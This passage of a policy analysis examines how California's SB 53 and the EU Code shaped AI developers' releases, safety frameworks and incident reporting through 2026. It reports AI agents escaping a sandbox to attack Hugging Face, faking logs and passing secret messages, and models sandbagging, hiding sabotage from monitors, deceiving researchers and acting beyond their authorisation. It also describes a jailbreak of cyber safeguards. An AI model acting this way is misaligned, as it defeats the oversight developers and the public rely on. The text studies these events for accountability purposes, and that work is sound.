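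Williams and Freund initially viewed Anthropic's revision negatively but came to see it more positively. They worry that losing the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse. But they had never thought a pause likely, and they note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. They also value the new Risk Reports, which require Anthropic to explain its decisions to proceed, although the company still largely assesses itself.

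The February change does not strictly contradict Anthropic's claim about SB 53, which in context was that the law would protect transparency practices such as publishing a framework and system cards. The law does require those practices. There is little evidence that this protection has made much difference so far, because no covered developer is known to have stopped publishing a framework before the law either. The claim does not hold for substantive promises such as a pause. SB 53 did not apply to the voluntary policy, and it would have made little difference if it had, because Anthropic published the new text and a long explanation on the same day, which is all the 30-day rule would have required.

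Zhu found that Anthropic's roughly 14,000-word account of the revision did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes and omitted 27 altogether. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. An earlier loosening of the pause commitment, in October 2024, attracted much less attention. Anthropic replaced a general promise to pause or delay with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" when required safeguards were not ready, and did not mention the change in its changelog. Anthropic was more open about changing the pause commitment in 2026 than in 2024, but it had started publishing marked-up copies of its policy in May 2025, four months before Newsom signed SB 53.

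A stronger law might have removed Anthropic's main reason for dropping the commitment, which was that competitors did not have to adopt the same safeguards. SB 53 does not require them to. Williams and Freund conclude that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should be pushing harder for rules that bind everyone.

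## Testing and published risk assessments at model releases

A framework matters most when a company decides whether to release a finished model. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of release, but the leading developers already put most of its contents in their system cards. Any effect of the law should therefore be clearest for the kinds of release that used to come with a late report or none.

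### Eight releases before and after the duties began

| Release | Report on release day | Summary of catastrophic-risk tests | Outside evaluators | New safety test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI, February 2025) | No | None | None reported | None reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | About three weeks late | Very little at first | Not clear | Not clear |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI, April 2025) | No | None | None reported | None reported |
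| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attacks on a simulated network |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI, November 2025) | Yes | Yes | Probably | More network scenarios |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Yes | Yes | Four organisations | Four more network scenarios |
| Deep Think update (Google, February 2026) | No new report | Google relied on an earlier model's | None reported | Google mentioned extra tests but gave no details |
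| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Yes | Yes, under its voluntary framework | Yes | Several tests of whether the model respects limits |

The first four releases came before the EU duties began in August 2025, the fifth came between then and the start of SB 53, and the last three came after both had taken effect. The set shows the range of practice, but it is hand-picked, so it can't be used to estimate a rate of compliance.

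In early 2025, three large developers released models with a late report or none. xAI published no report for Grok 3. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 but did not publish its model card, a short version of a system card, until April 16. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The next day, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", though the company itself decided which releases counted.

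SB 53 takes part of that decision away from developers, because it defines a frontier model by training compute and also requires a report for a substantially modified version of an existing one. But developers can still argue about what counts as a substantial modification. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update materially increases performance.

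A Google spokesperson first told The Midas Project, whose tracking Gallagher draws on, that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that further evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used a new frontier model for seven days before Google reported on it, compared with about three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two releases are too few to show that the law shortened the gap.

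xAI became more open after the EU duties began, but the results did not stop its releases. One week after publishing its August 2025 framework, which already set the 50% limit on dishonest answers, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which was dishonest in 71.9% of cases. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for a model that acts on its own. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, just inside the limit. xAI was now publishing safety results, which it had not done for Grok 3, but it released a model that exceeded its own limit.

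Anthropic's practice changed the least. The company published a system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, a year later, a 212-page one with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Where the new tests came from

OpenAI was regularly adding safety tests before SB 53 took effect. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) lists the additions for cybersecurity. In April 2025 the company introduced its Cyber Range, in which a model must plan and carry out a complete attack on a simulated network. In July it replaced hacking puzzles that had become too easy, and it added Cyber Range scenarios in August and November. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, OpenAI expected models to cross its "High" threshold for cyber capability soon.

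The four scenarios it added in February 2026 continued this series. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of the 15 scenarios, and its predecessor solved 8. It added the scenarios as the models became more capable, and nothing about their timing or content suggests a legal cause.

Outside evaluation of GPT-5.3-Codex also mostly continued earlier practice. Four organisations tested the model: the security company Irregular, Apollo Research (which studies deceptive behaviour in AI), and the American and British government institutes, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The government institutes had already received early access to recent Codex models and GPT-5.2.

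These testers could find problems but had no power to delay the release. In about ten hours, the British institute developed a single message that got around OpenAI's cyber safeguards. With up to 200 attempts per request, the message worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests. OpenAI's own red-teamers found six methods that worked on every example they were assigned. OpenAI said it would fix these six but judged that they did not need to block the launch because other safeguards remained. SB 53 requires developers to disclose outside evaluators' involvement, but not to obtain their approval.

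The tests changed more between July and September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several new tests of whether a model respects limits on what it may do. In one test, designed after the attack, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone.

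| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the planted target | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board for agents | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI built these situations to provoke misconduct and ran the first three without its usual safeguards, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that a score of zero in one test doesn't show that Astra would respect limits elsewhere. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol are still notable because OpenAI released that model in July, before it built at least two of the four tests. SB 53 lets developers choose their own tests, so in July a developer could have published everything the law requires without measuring this behaviour.

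### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, 35 days after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High cyber rating calls for safeguards against misuse, in which outsiders use the model for attacks, and misalignment, in which the model deceives its supervisors or sabotages research while working inside OpenAI. For misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and asked frequent users of risky functions to verify their identity. The Midas Project alleged that the misalignment safeguards were missing and that OpenAI had therefore broken a commitment that SB 53 made binding, but OpenAI denied this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI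 disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

The argument is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The table has one column for the harm a capability could cause and another for the safeguards required. In the safeguards column for High cyber capability, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and attaches no other condition. The phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appears only in the harm column, where it introduces a scenario in which a model escapes OpenAI's sandboxes (isolated environments) or monitoring. Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to complete a serious cyberattack.

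In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that this wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. This reading has some logic, because safeguards against the harm in the first column would have little purpose for other models if only an autonomous model could cause that harm.

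But The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a potential response when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High in any tracked category. If the cyber row applied only to autonomous models, it would largely repeat that provision. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that he did not find the documents ambiguous. Gallagher notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

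OpenAI could have clarified the framework before the release, as The Midas Project argued. Instead, it explained its interpretation in the system card on release day. It promised to make the meaning more explicit in a later version of the framework, which it was still preparing in August. SB 53's 30-day rule covers only material modifications, so it mattered legally whether this was a clarification or a change.

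OpenAI's reading also depends on a capability that it could not measure well. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of tasks on a computer's command line. The evidence in the system card points both ways:

- CAISI saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.
- OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
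- The model solved none of Irregular's challenges that required planning and carrying out an attack in several stages under realistic constraints.
- Apollo found that the model was better at sabotage than earlier models but rarely acted deceptively. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rely on a model being incapable.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not rule out that level, but it did not apply the same rule to autonomy. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated the autonomy capability in substitute tests and that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this judgement.

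There was less disagreement about the safeguards themselves. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months, but it checked their actions only after the fact, and it wrote in the card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. So if the requirement applied, OpenAI had not met it. The law made this a possible legal violation and gave OpenAI a reason to respond publicly, but there is no sign that the law made OpenAI add the safeguards before release.

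The Hugging Face attack reopened the question because the models involved had reportedly operated on their own for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, asking where the safeguards were now that autonomy was no longer in doubt. By September, OpenAI accepted that Astra's cyber capabilities and autonomy required safeguards even for internal use. Citing the attack and Astra's capabilities, it now monitored all of the model's tool use, alerted staff who could stop a task, and blocked wider internal access until the model passed alignment tests.

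### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times in a year. The complaint concerned the risk tiers in OpenAI's legal framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, and covered the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the system cards for these models neither assigned them a tier nor mentioned the tiers. OpenAI had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead.

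OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance and again called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Johnston said that SB 53 lets a company choose its own rules but then requires the company to follow them.

The legal framework's wording is less definite than the complaint suggests. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI has no tiers for harmful manipulation, so it could not have assigned one. It promised to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but did not explicitly promise to publish the tier.

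In another passage that supports The Midas Project's case, OpenAI wrote that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, and that this is what California's law calls a transparency report. The law requires that report to include a public summary of catastrophic-risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under its legal framework, the public should be able to find at least a summary of the result.

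The omission matters more for some risks than for others. It matters little for cyberattacks, because readers can work out the tier from OpenAI's rating of Astra as "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, which corresponds to tier 3 in the legal framework.

Readers can't do the same for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework covers only part of it, mainly AI self-improvement. According to the Astra card, when OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and sometimes hid sabotage from the company's internal monitors. In the legal framework, tier 2 describes a model that can reliably evade detection, and tier 3 describes one so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion. These results bear directly on the choice of tier, but by Forlini's account OpenAI did not say which tier it had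 chosen.

The Astra card reports many tests of deception, unauthorised actions and evasion, which weakens any accusation that OpenAI failed to test for loss of control. The complaint is stronger as an accusation that OpenAI adopted a legal framework in May and did not visibly use it for its next three releases. If the company made those release decisions under the voluntary framework alone, the legal framework had little influence on them.

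### Models that developers delayed or withheld

Decisions to delay or withhold a model provide better evidence of changed conduct than system cards do, because they cost the developer money. Developers made at least five such decisions in 2026:

| Month | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI delays full programming access to GPT-5.3-Codex | High cyber rating |
| April | Anthropic withholds Mythos from general release | Ability to find software vulnerabilities |
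| August | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability |
| August | OpenAI puts its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | Safety concerns after the Hugging Face attack |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |

In February, paying customers could use GPT-5.3-Codex through OpenAI's own products, but the company delayed full access through its API, the interface that lets other software run a model automatically and at scale. Fortune (2026) connected the delay to OpenAI's view that the model had reached a new level of cyber risk. OpenAI made the decision under its Preparedness Framework, which it had not yet supplemented with a separate legal framework. The law and the internal standard therefore supported the same decision, so the delay doesn't show which of them influenced OpenAI.

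Astra's case is clearer. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out Critical capability under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then paused internal work that didn't meet its new safeguards until that work complied. It released Astra 27 days after the announcement but initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. OpenAI was at least partly following its voluntary promise to halt development at this level, a promise it had left out of its legal framework.

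OpenAI also treated the existing law as insufficient. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported that the company was asking for a stronger SB 53 while its largest planned training run was on hold. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, also wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards. Such rules would bind OpenAI's competitors, so it had a commercial reason to support them once it had slowed its own work.

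GPT-6.1 Astra is the only model in the table that its developer cancelled. OpenAI had planned to release it in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, reports that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help, but that it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said it cancelled the release because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*).

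GPT-6.1 Astra failed a standard that concerned the same behaviour as the tests OpenAI had introduced for GPT-6 Astra. Most likely, the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to test more closely for unauthorised actions, and GPT-6.1 Astra then did badly on those tests. OpenAI did not cite a law or a federal request as a reason for scrapping the model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and gives OpenAI credit for it, but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

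SB 53 may still have had some influence. In its legal framework, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, and it listed deception and unauthorised action among the signs of a loss-of-control risk. Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI's own staff found that the model fell short would have given California unusually good evidence of a violation, two weeks after The Midas Project's second complaint. OpenAI's lawyers must have known this. But the company also had reason to fear ordinary liability. In November, the California Attorney General sued over the Hugging Face attack, and the caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited unfair-competition and nuisance statutes, which apply regardless of training compute.

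In its policy statements, OpenAI has tied such decisions to its voluntary framework, writing that it would slow or stop systems it could not make safe enough, "as required per our preparedness framework". The five decisions seem to have been based mainly on capability, incidents and company standards.

### Risk reports that outsiders cannot read

Developers also send regulators confidential reports, which could show effects of the law that system cards do not. In California, large developers send OES summaries of the risks from using their models internally. O'Melveny, a law firm, notes that state agencies must develop procedures for receiving them. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether a developer filed one, how long it was or whether it described a real test.

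This secrecy affects a duty that had no equivalent in the White House or Seoul commitments. If having to tell OES about the risks led a developer to start testing models before giving them to its own engineers, the evidence would be in these summaries and the company's internal records. OpenAI introduced such a test for Astra, but it publicly linked its stricter internal controls to the Hugging Face attack and the model's cyber capability.

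In Europe, signatories to the Code of Practice send model reports to the AI Office. According to OpenAI's legal framework, these reports should contain the results of the risk assessment, a justification for accepting the remaining risk, and the conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update them. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October, so the exception for upcoming releases could apply often.

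OpenAI may have recorded the missing risk tiers in these reports. If so, it applied its legal framework without showing the result in its system cards, and the AI Office knows more than the public about how OpenAI rated Astra's risk of loss of control. But a confidential filing in Europe would not settle the California complaint, because SB 53 requires a public summary.

The OES summaries for the first half of 2026 would be especially informative because OpenAI was then using its most capable models internally, and the models that attacked Hugging Face in July included one it had not released. A spring summary could show whether OpenAI had assessed the risk of such a model escaping its test environment, and what it told the state about its safeguards.

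## Incident reporting and whistleblower channels

SB 53's rules on incident reports and whistleblowers go beyond what developers had already pledged, so they are more likely than the duties to publish frameworks and system cards to have created new internal processes. An attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 publicly tested the reporting duty, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack.

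### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | Harm the definition requires |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
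| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it |

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to OES, and 24 hours to alert an authority such as the police if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On OES's reporting form, they must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. They don't have to explain the cause, how they noticed the problem or what they have changed since, so a one-paragraph report could be enough.

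The reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, but the law sets no minimum for monitoring, so a company that monitors less will discover fewer incidents and have to file fewer reports.

According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, amendments late in the legislative process narrowed the definition of a reportable incident by requiring death or bodily injury in the categories for model weights and loss of control. Before that, a theft of weights was reportable even if it injured no one. Under the final text, if a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights, the developer would not have to tell California unless the theft led to an injury or a catastrophe.

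### Response plans and a state portal

The California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers can confidentially submit incident reports and summaries of internal risks. Members of the public can also report incidents there.

OpenAI has described its process in more detail than any other developer. Under the incident response plan in its legal framework, OpenAI checks whether any law requires it to report an incident. The plan covers more kinds of incident than the law does, and OpenAI keeps a separate plan for cybersecurity. Much of the plan could predate SB 53, but this reporting check is probably new, because it would have had little purpose before the European and Californian duties existed.

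It is not publicly known whether this check has ever led to a report. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and OES's first annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information is not due until 2027. At a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

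### The Hugging Face attack under the four definitions

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking and confined the models to a sandbox without internet access. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face without being told to, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 21.

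Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compare the attack with the four categories of reportable incident, which New York and Illinois define identically. They rule out three because the attack did not cause the required harm. The category for model weights requires an injury, and nobody was hurt. The damage was far from catastrophic. The attack fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control", but that category also requires death or injury. Without the late amendment, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack as a loss of control.

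The remaining category, deception, requires no injury, but an incident must meet several conditions at once. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have, because they got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But the agents might also have used every available means without hiding anything. Later evidence makes deception more likely. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI research nonprofit, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks much more like an attempt to subvert monitoring than getting around restrictions or using stolen answers does.

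Sources disagree on whether the exclusion for evaluations applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats it as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, and the statute's wording supports them. The statute excludes only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment and did not plan an attack on an outside company.

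The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that greater ability to hack autonomously raises the potential harm from a model, but so do most improvements in capability. If they all counted, the condition would exclude almost nothing. It presumably requires a closer connection to a catastrophe as the law defines it, and an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of that.

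It could reasonably be argued that the attack was reportable. It was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and it involved a model evading its developer's control. SB 53 counts both towards a catastrophic risk, although the attack fell short of the required scale. The deception category also covers a material increase in risk, even if the harm has not happened yet, and agents that can break into a technology company might do the same to a hospital network. But the statute doesn't say how large an increase is material, or whether to measure it against what the developer knew before the incident, so a company deciding whether to report can choose the reading that suits it.

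Arnold and Llerena's broader objection is that, under SB 53's definition, a developer must determine whether a model deceived anyone or became more dangerous before it has to report. Officials often need information from the developer to determine this themselves, and the purpose of a report is to provide that information.

California officials read the reporting requirement narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. An OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't address the fact that the AI company's own models carried out this attack, which made it unusual.

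Snow also spoke before METR and Redwood Research published their findings later that month, so his statement does not reflect all the evidence of deception. Deception may not have been prominent in the discussion. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised the duty as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and left out deception, the only category that could have applied.

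Even if the attack had qualified, it is unclear when the 15 days would have started. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission. If OpenAI "discovered" the incident on June 27, its report would have been due on July 12, while the attack was under way. If it discovered the incident only when it connected the attack to its own models, the deadline would have been August 5 at the latest.

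OpenAI's public statement of July 21 came before that later deadline and contained more than OES asks for on its form. California would therefore have learned very little from a legal report that it couldn't read online. Arnold and Llerena list what was still missing, including how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the agents had received, how OpenAI detected the breach, and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. They recommend that the law cover theft of weights and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and that agencies have the power to investigate and to refine the reporting rules. To limit the burden, they would allow longer deadlines for less urgent incidents.

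California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its definition of a critical safety incident. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated", but in its yearly review the Department of Technology makes recommendations only about which models and developers the law covers.

### What companies disclosed without a duty

Much of what the public knows about these failures came from the companies, though usually after someone else had acted first.

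| Date in 2026 | Disclosure | What preceded it |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face had published the intrusion five days earlier |
| July 30 | Anthropic reports three intrusions by its models | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Weeks after the attack | Meta says its models hacked real systems during testing | OpenAI's disclosure |
| September 5 | OpenAI confirms that its agents wrote to a German wiki | Outside researchers had published their findings the day before |
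| September 16 | OpenAI publishes six more cases and a disclosure procedure | Criticism of its silence about the wiki |
| November | The attorney general says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents over 80 times in testing | A state investigation with subpoenas |

In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru says that the company reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs because of the OpenAI incident. It found three cases in which models had got into real organisations' systems from a test environment that had internet access by mistake. Anthropic then stopped the testing, notified the organisations and brought in an outside group to review the cases. SB 53 had been in force for seven months by then, but it had not led Anthropic to find these intrusions.

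The wiki case shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant site for software developers. A Reuters report, cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, said OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and the wiki as an example of misalignment, similar to others it had already shared. So although its response plan covered a broad range of safety incidents, the company had no settled rule for publicly disclosing one that caused no obvious harm.

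OpenAI then wrote such a rule. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe cases in which models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they were not authorised to use, or uploaded files to public websites. The earliest dated from October 2025. One unreleased model put instructions to ignore developer messages into summaries it wrote for its own later use. Some of these cases look more deceptive than the Hugging Face attack in July, but they are even further from a catastrophe, so SB 53 almost certainly did not require OpenAI to report them.

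| | SB 53 | OpenAI's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Misaligned behaviour, even if its significance is uncertain |
| Who gets the report | OES, confidentially | The public |
| Deadline for simple cases | 15 days | 6 business days |
| Deadline after a minor investigation | 15 days | 12 business days |
| Deadline for complex cases involving other companies | 15 days | No fixed limit |
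| Consequence of missing it | Civil penalty for a large developer | None in law |

OpenAI's procedure covers much more than the law does and is usually about as fast, since 12 business days is a little over two weeks. But it is weakest when another company is a victim, as in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI can change it at any time.

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting "voluntarily" because no industry-wide disclosure standard existed. No SB 53 deadline appears to have prompted any of the disclosures in the table. But other legal pressure was growing. By early September, 15 states had demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack, and California's attorney general was investigating it. This gave OpenAI good reason to publish its failures before a prosecutor did.

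The figure of more than 80 incidents is the best evidence of what legal compulsion can add. The California Attorney General's office obtained the admission while investigating OpenAI under powers unrelated to training compute. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Without those details, it is unclear how many of the 80 were serious or how many OpenAI had already published. But 80 is far more than the handful of cases OpenAI had described by mid-September.

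Voluntary disclosure also makes companies hard to compare. KQED noted in July that silence from Google DeepMind, xAI and others did not mean their models had never escaped. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't. OpenAI looks worse than its competitors partly because more is known about it. Even the METR and Redwood Research investigation depended on OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited it to 18 days of activity, and the investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response.

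### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the attack

In July, Senator Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September, he told Mission Local that he believed the attack "would have been covered by SB 1047", his earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed. He was running for Congress and had an interest in being proved right, but the text of SB 1047 gives his claim considerable support.

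SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. It defined an incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in any of four ways, including a model acting autonomously other than at a user's request and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The attack fits both descriptions, and neither requires injury or deception. The 72 hours would have started once OpenAI knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, which would have made the June warning signs harder to set aside.

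The bill still required an incident to demonstrably increase the risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or something comparably grave. OpenAI could have argued, much as it could under SB 53, that an intrusion with limited damage did not meet this condition. Wiener is probably right that OpenAI would have had to report the attack, but the bill's text is not conclusive.

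It is much less certain that SB 1047 would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the bill would have started work on mandatory audits and required companies to take additional measures against loss of control. Both might have helped. The shutdown capability required by the bill would have been useful only if OpenAI had known that it needed to shut something down. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

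### OpenAI's proposed amendments and the European duty

The Next Web reported that OpenAI became the first major developer to request changes to SB 53 when it asked for a stronger version of the law on August 21, 2026. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) added that developers should have to notify affected organisations promptly in writing.

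A monitoring duty would fix a weakness in SB 53, whose deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident. But the proposal closely matches the incident that had just embarrassed OpenAI and would leave out several others. The table applies the proposal and two existing sets of rules to the known cases. The entries are judgements based on public accounts, except that OES itself ruled out the Hugging Face attack.

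| Incident | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposal | European Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | No | Yes | Probably |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | No | Yes, if the models reached protected systems or confidential data | Possibly |
| OpenAI agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems in July | Probably not | No outside organisation to notify | Possibly |
| Posts on the German wiki | No | Probably not | No clear category |
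| Models hiding mistakes from OpenAI | Probably not | No | No clear category |

OpenAI's change of position drew some scepticism. It had lobbied against SB 53 and, according to The Next Web, did not support the bill until Newsom signed it. Calvin found OpenAI's claim of support "a little funny" but welcomed the specific request, because policymakers were still getting used to the idea that a model can be dangerous before release.

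Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI company AI Squared, raised a different objection in an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He argued that monitoring and security rules would cost smaller developers more and protect OpenAI from competition, though he accepted that the rules might be necessary. If the new duties applied to every frontier developer, as SB 53's incident duty does, a start-up that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would have to comply. The objection would be much weaker if lawmakers limited the new duties to companies with revenue above $500 million.

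The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. On September 9 OpenAI endorsed four bills that the legislature had passed, on independent safety assessments, AI auditors, young people's use of chatbots, and gene synthesis. As OpenAI described them, none changed the incident rules.

The European duty was already broader. According to The Next Web, signatories to the Code of Practice must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15 days. The reports go to the AI Office and national authorities. An attack on another company's servers fits the first category fairly well, so Europe's rules are more likely than California's to have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The public can't see whether OpenAI did. The Code doesn't require public disclosure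 either, so a duty to report in Europe would not explain why OpenAI published its account on July 21.

### Whistleblower channels

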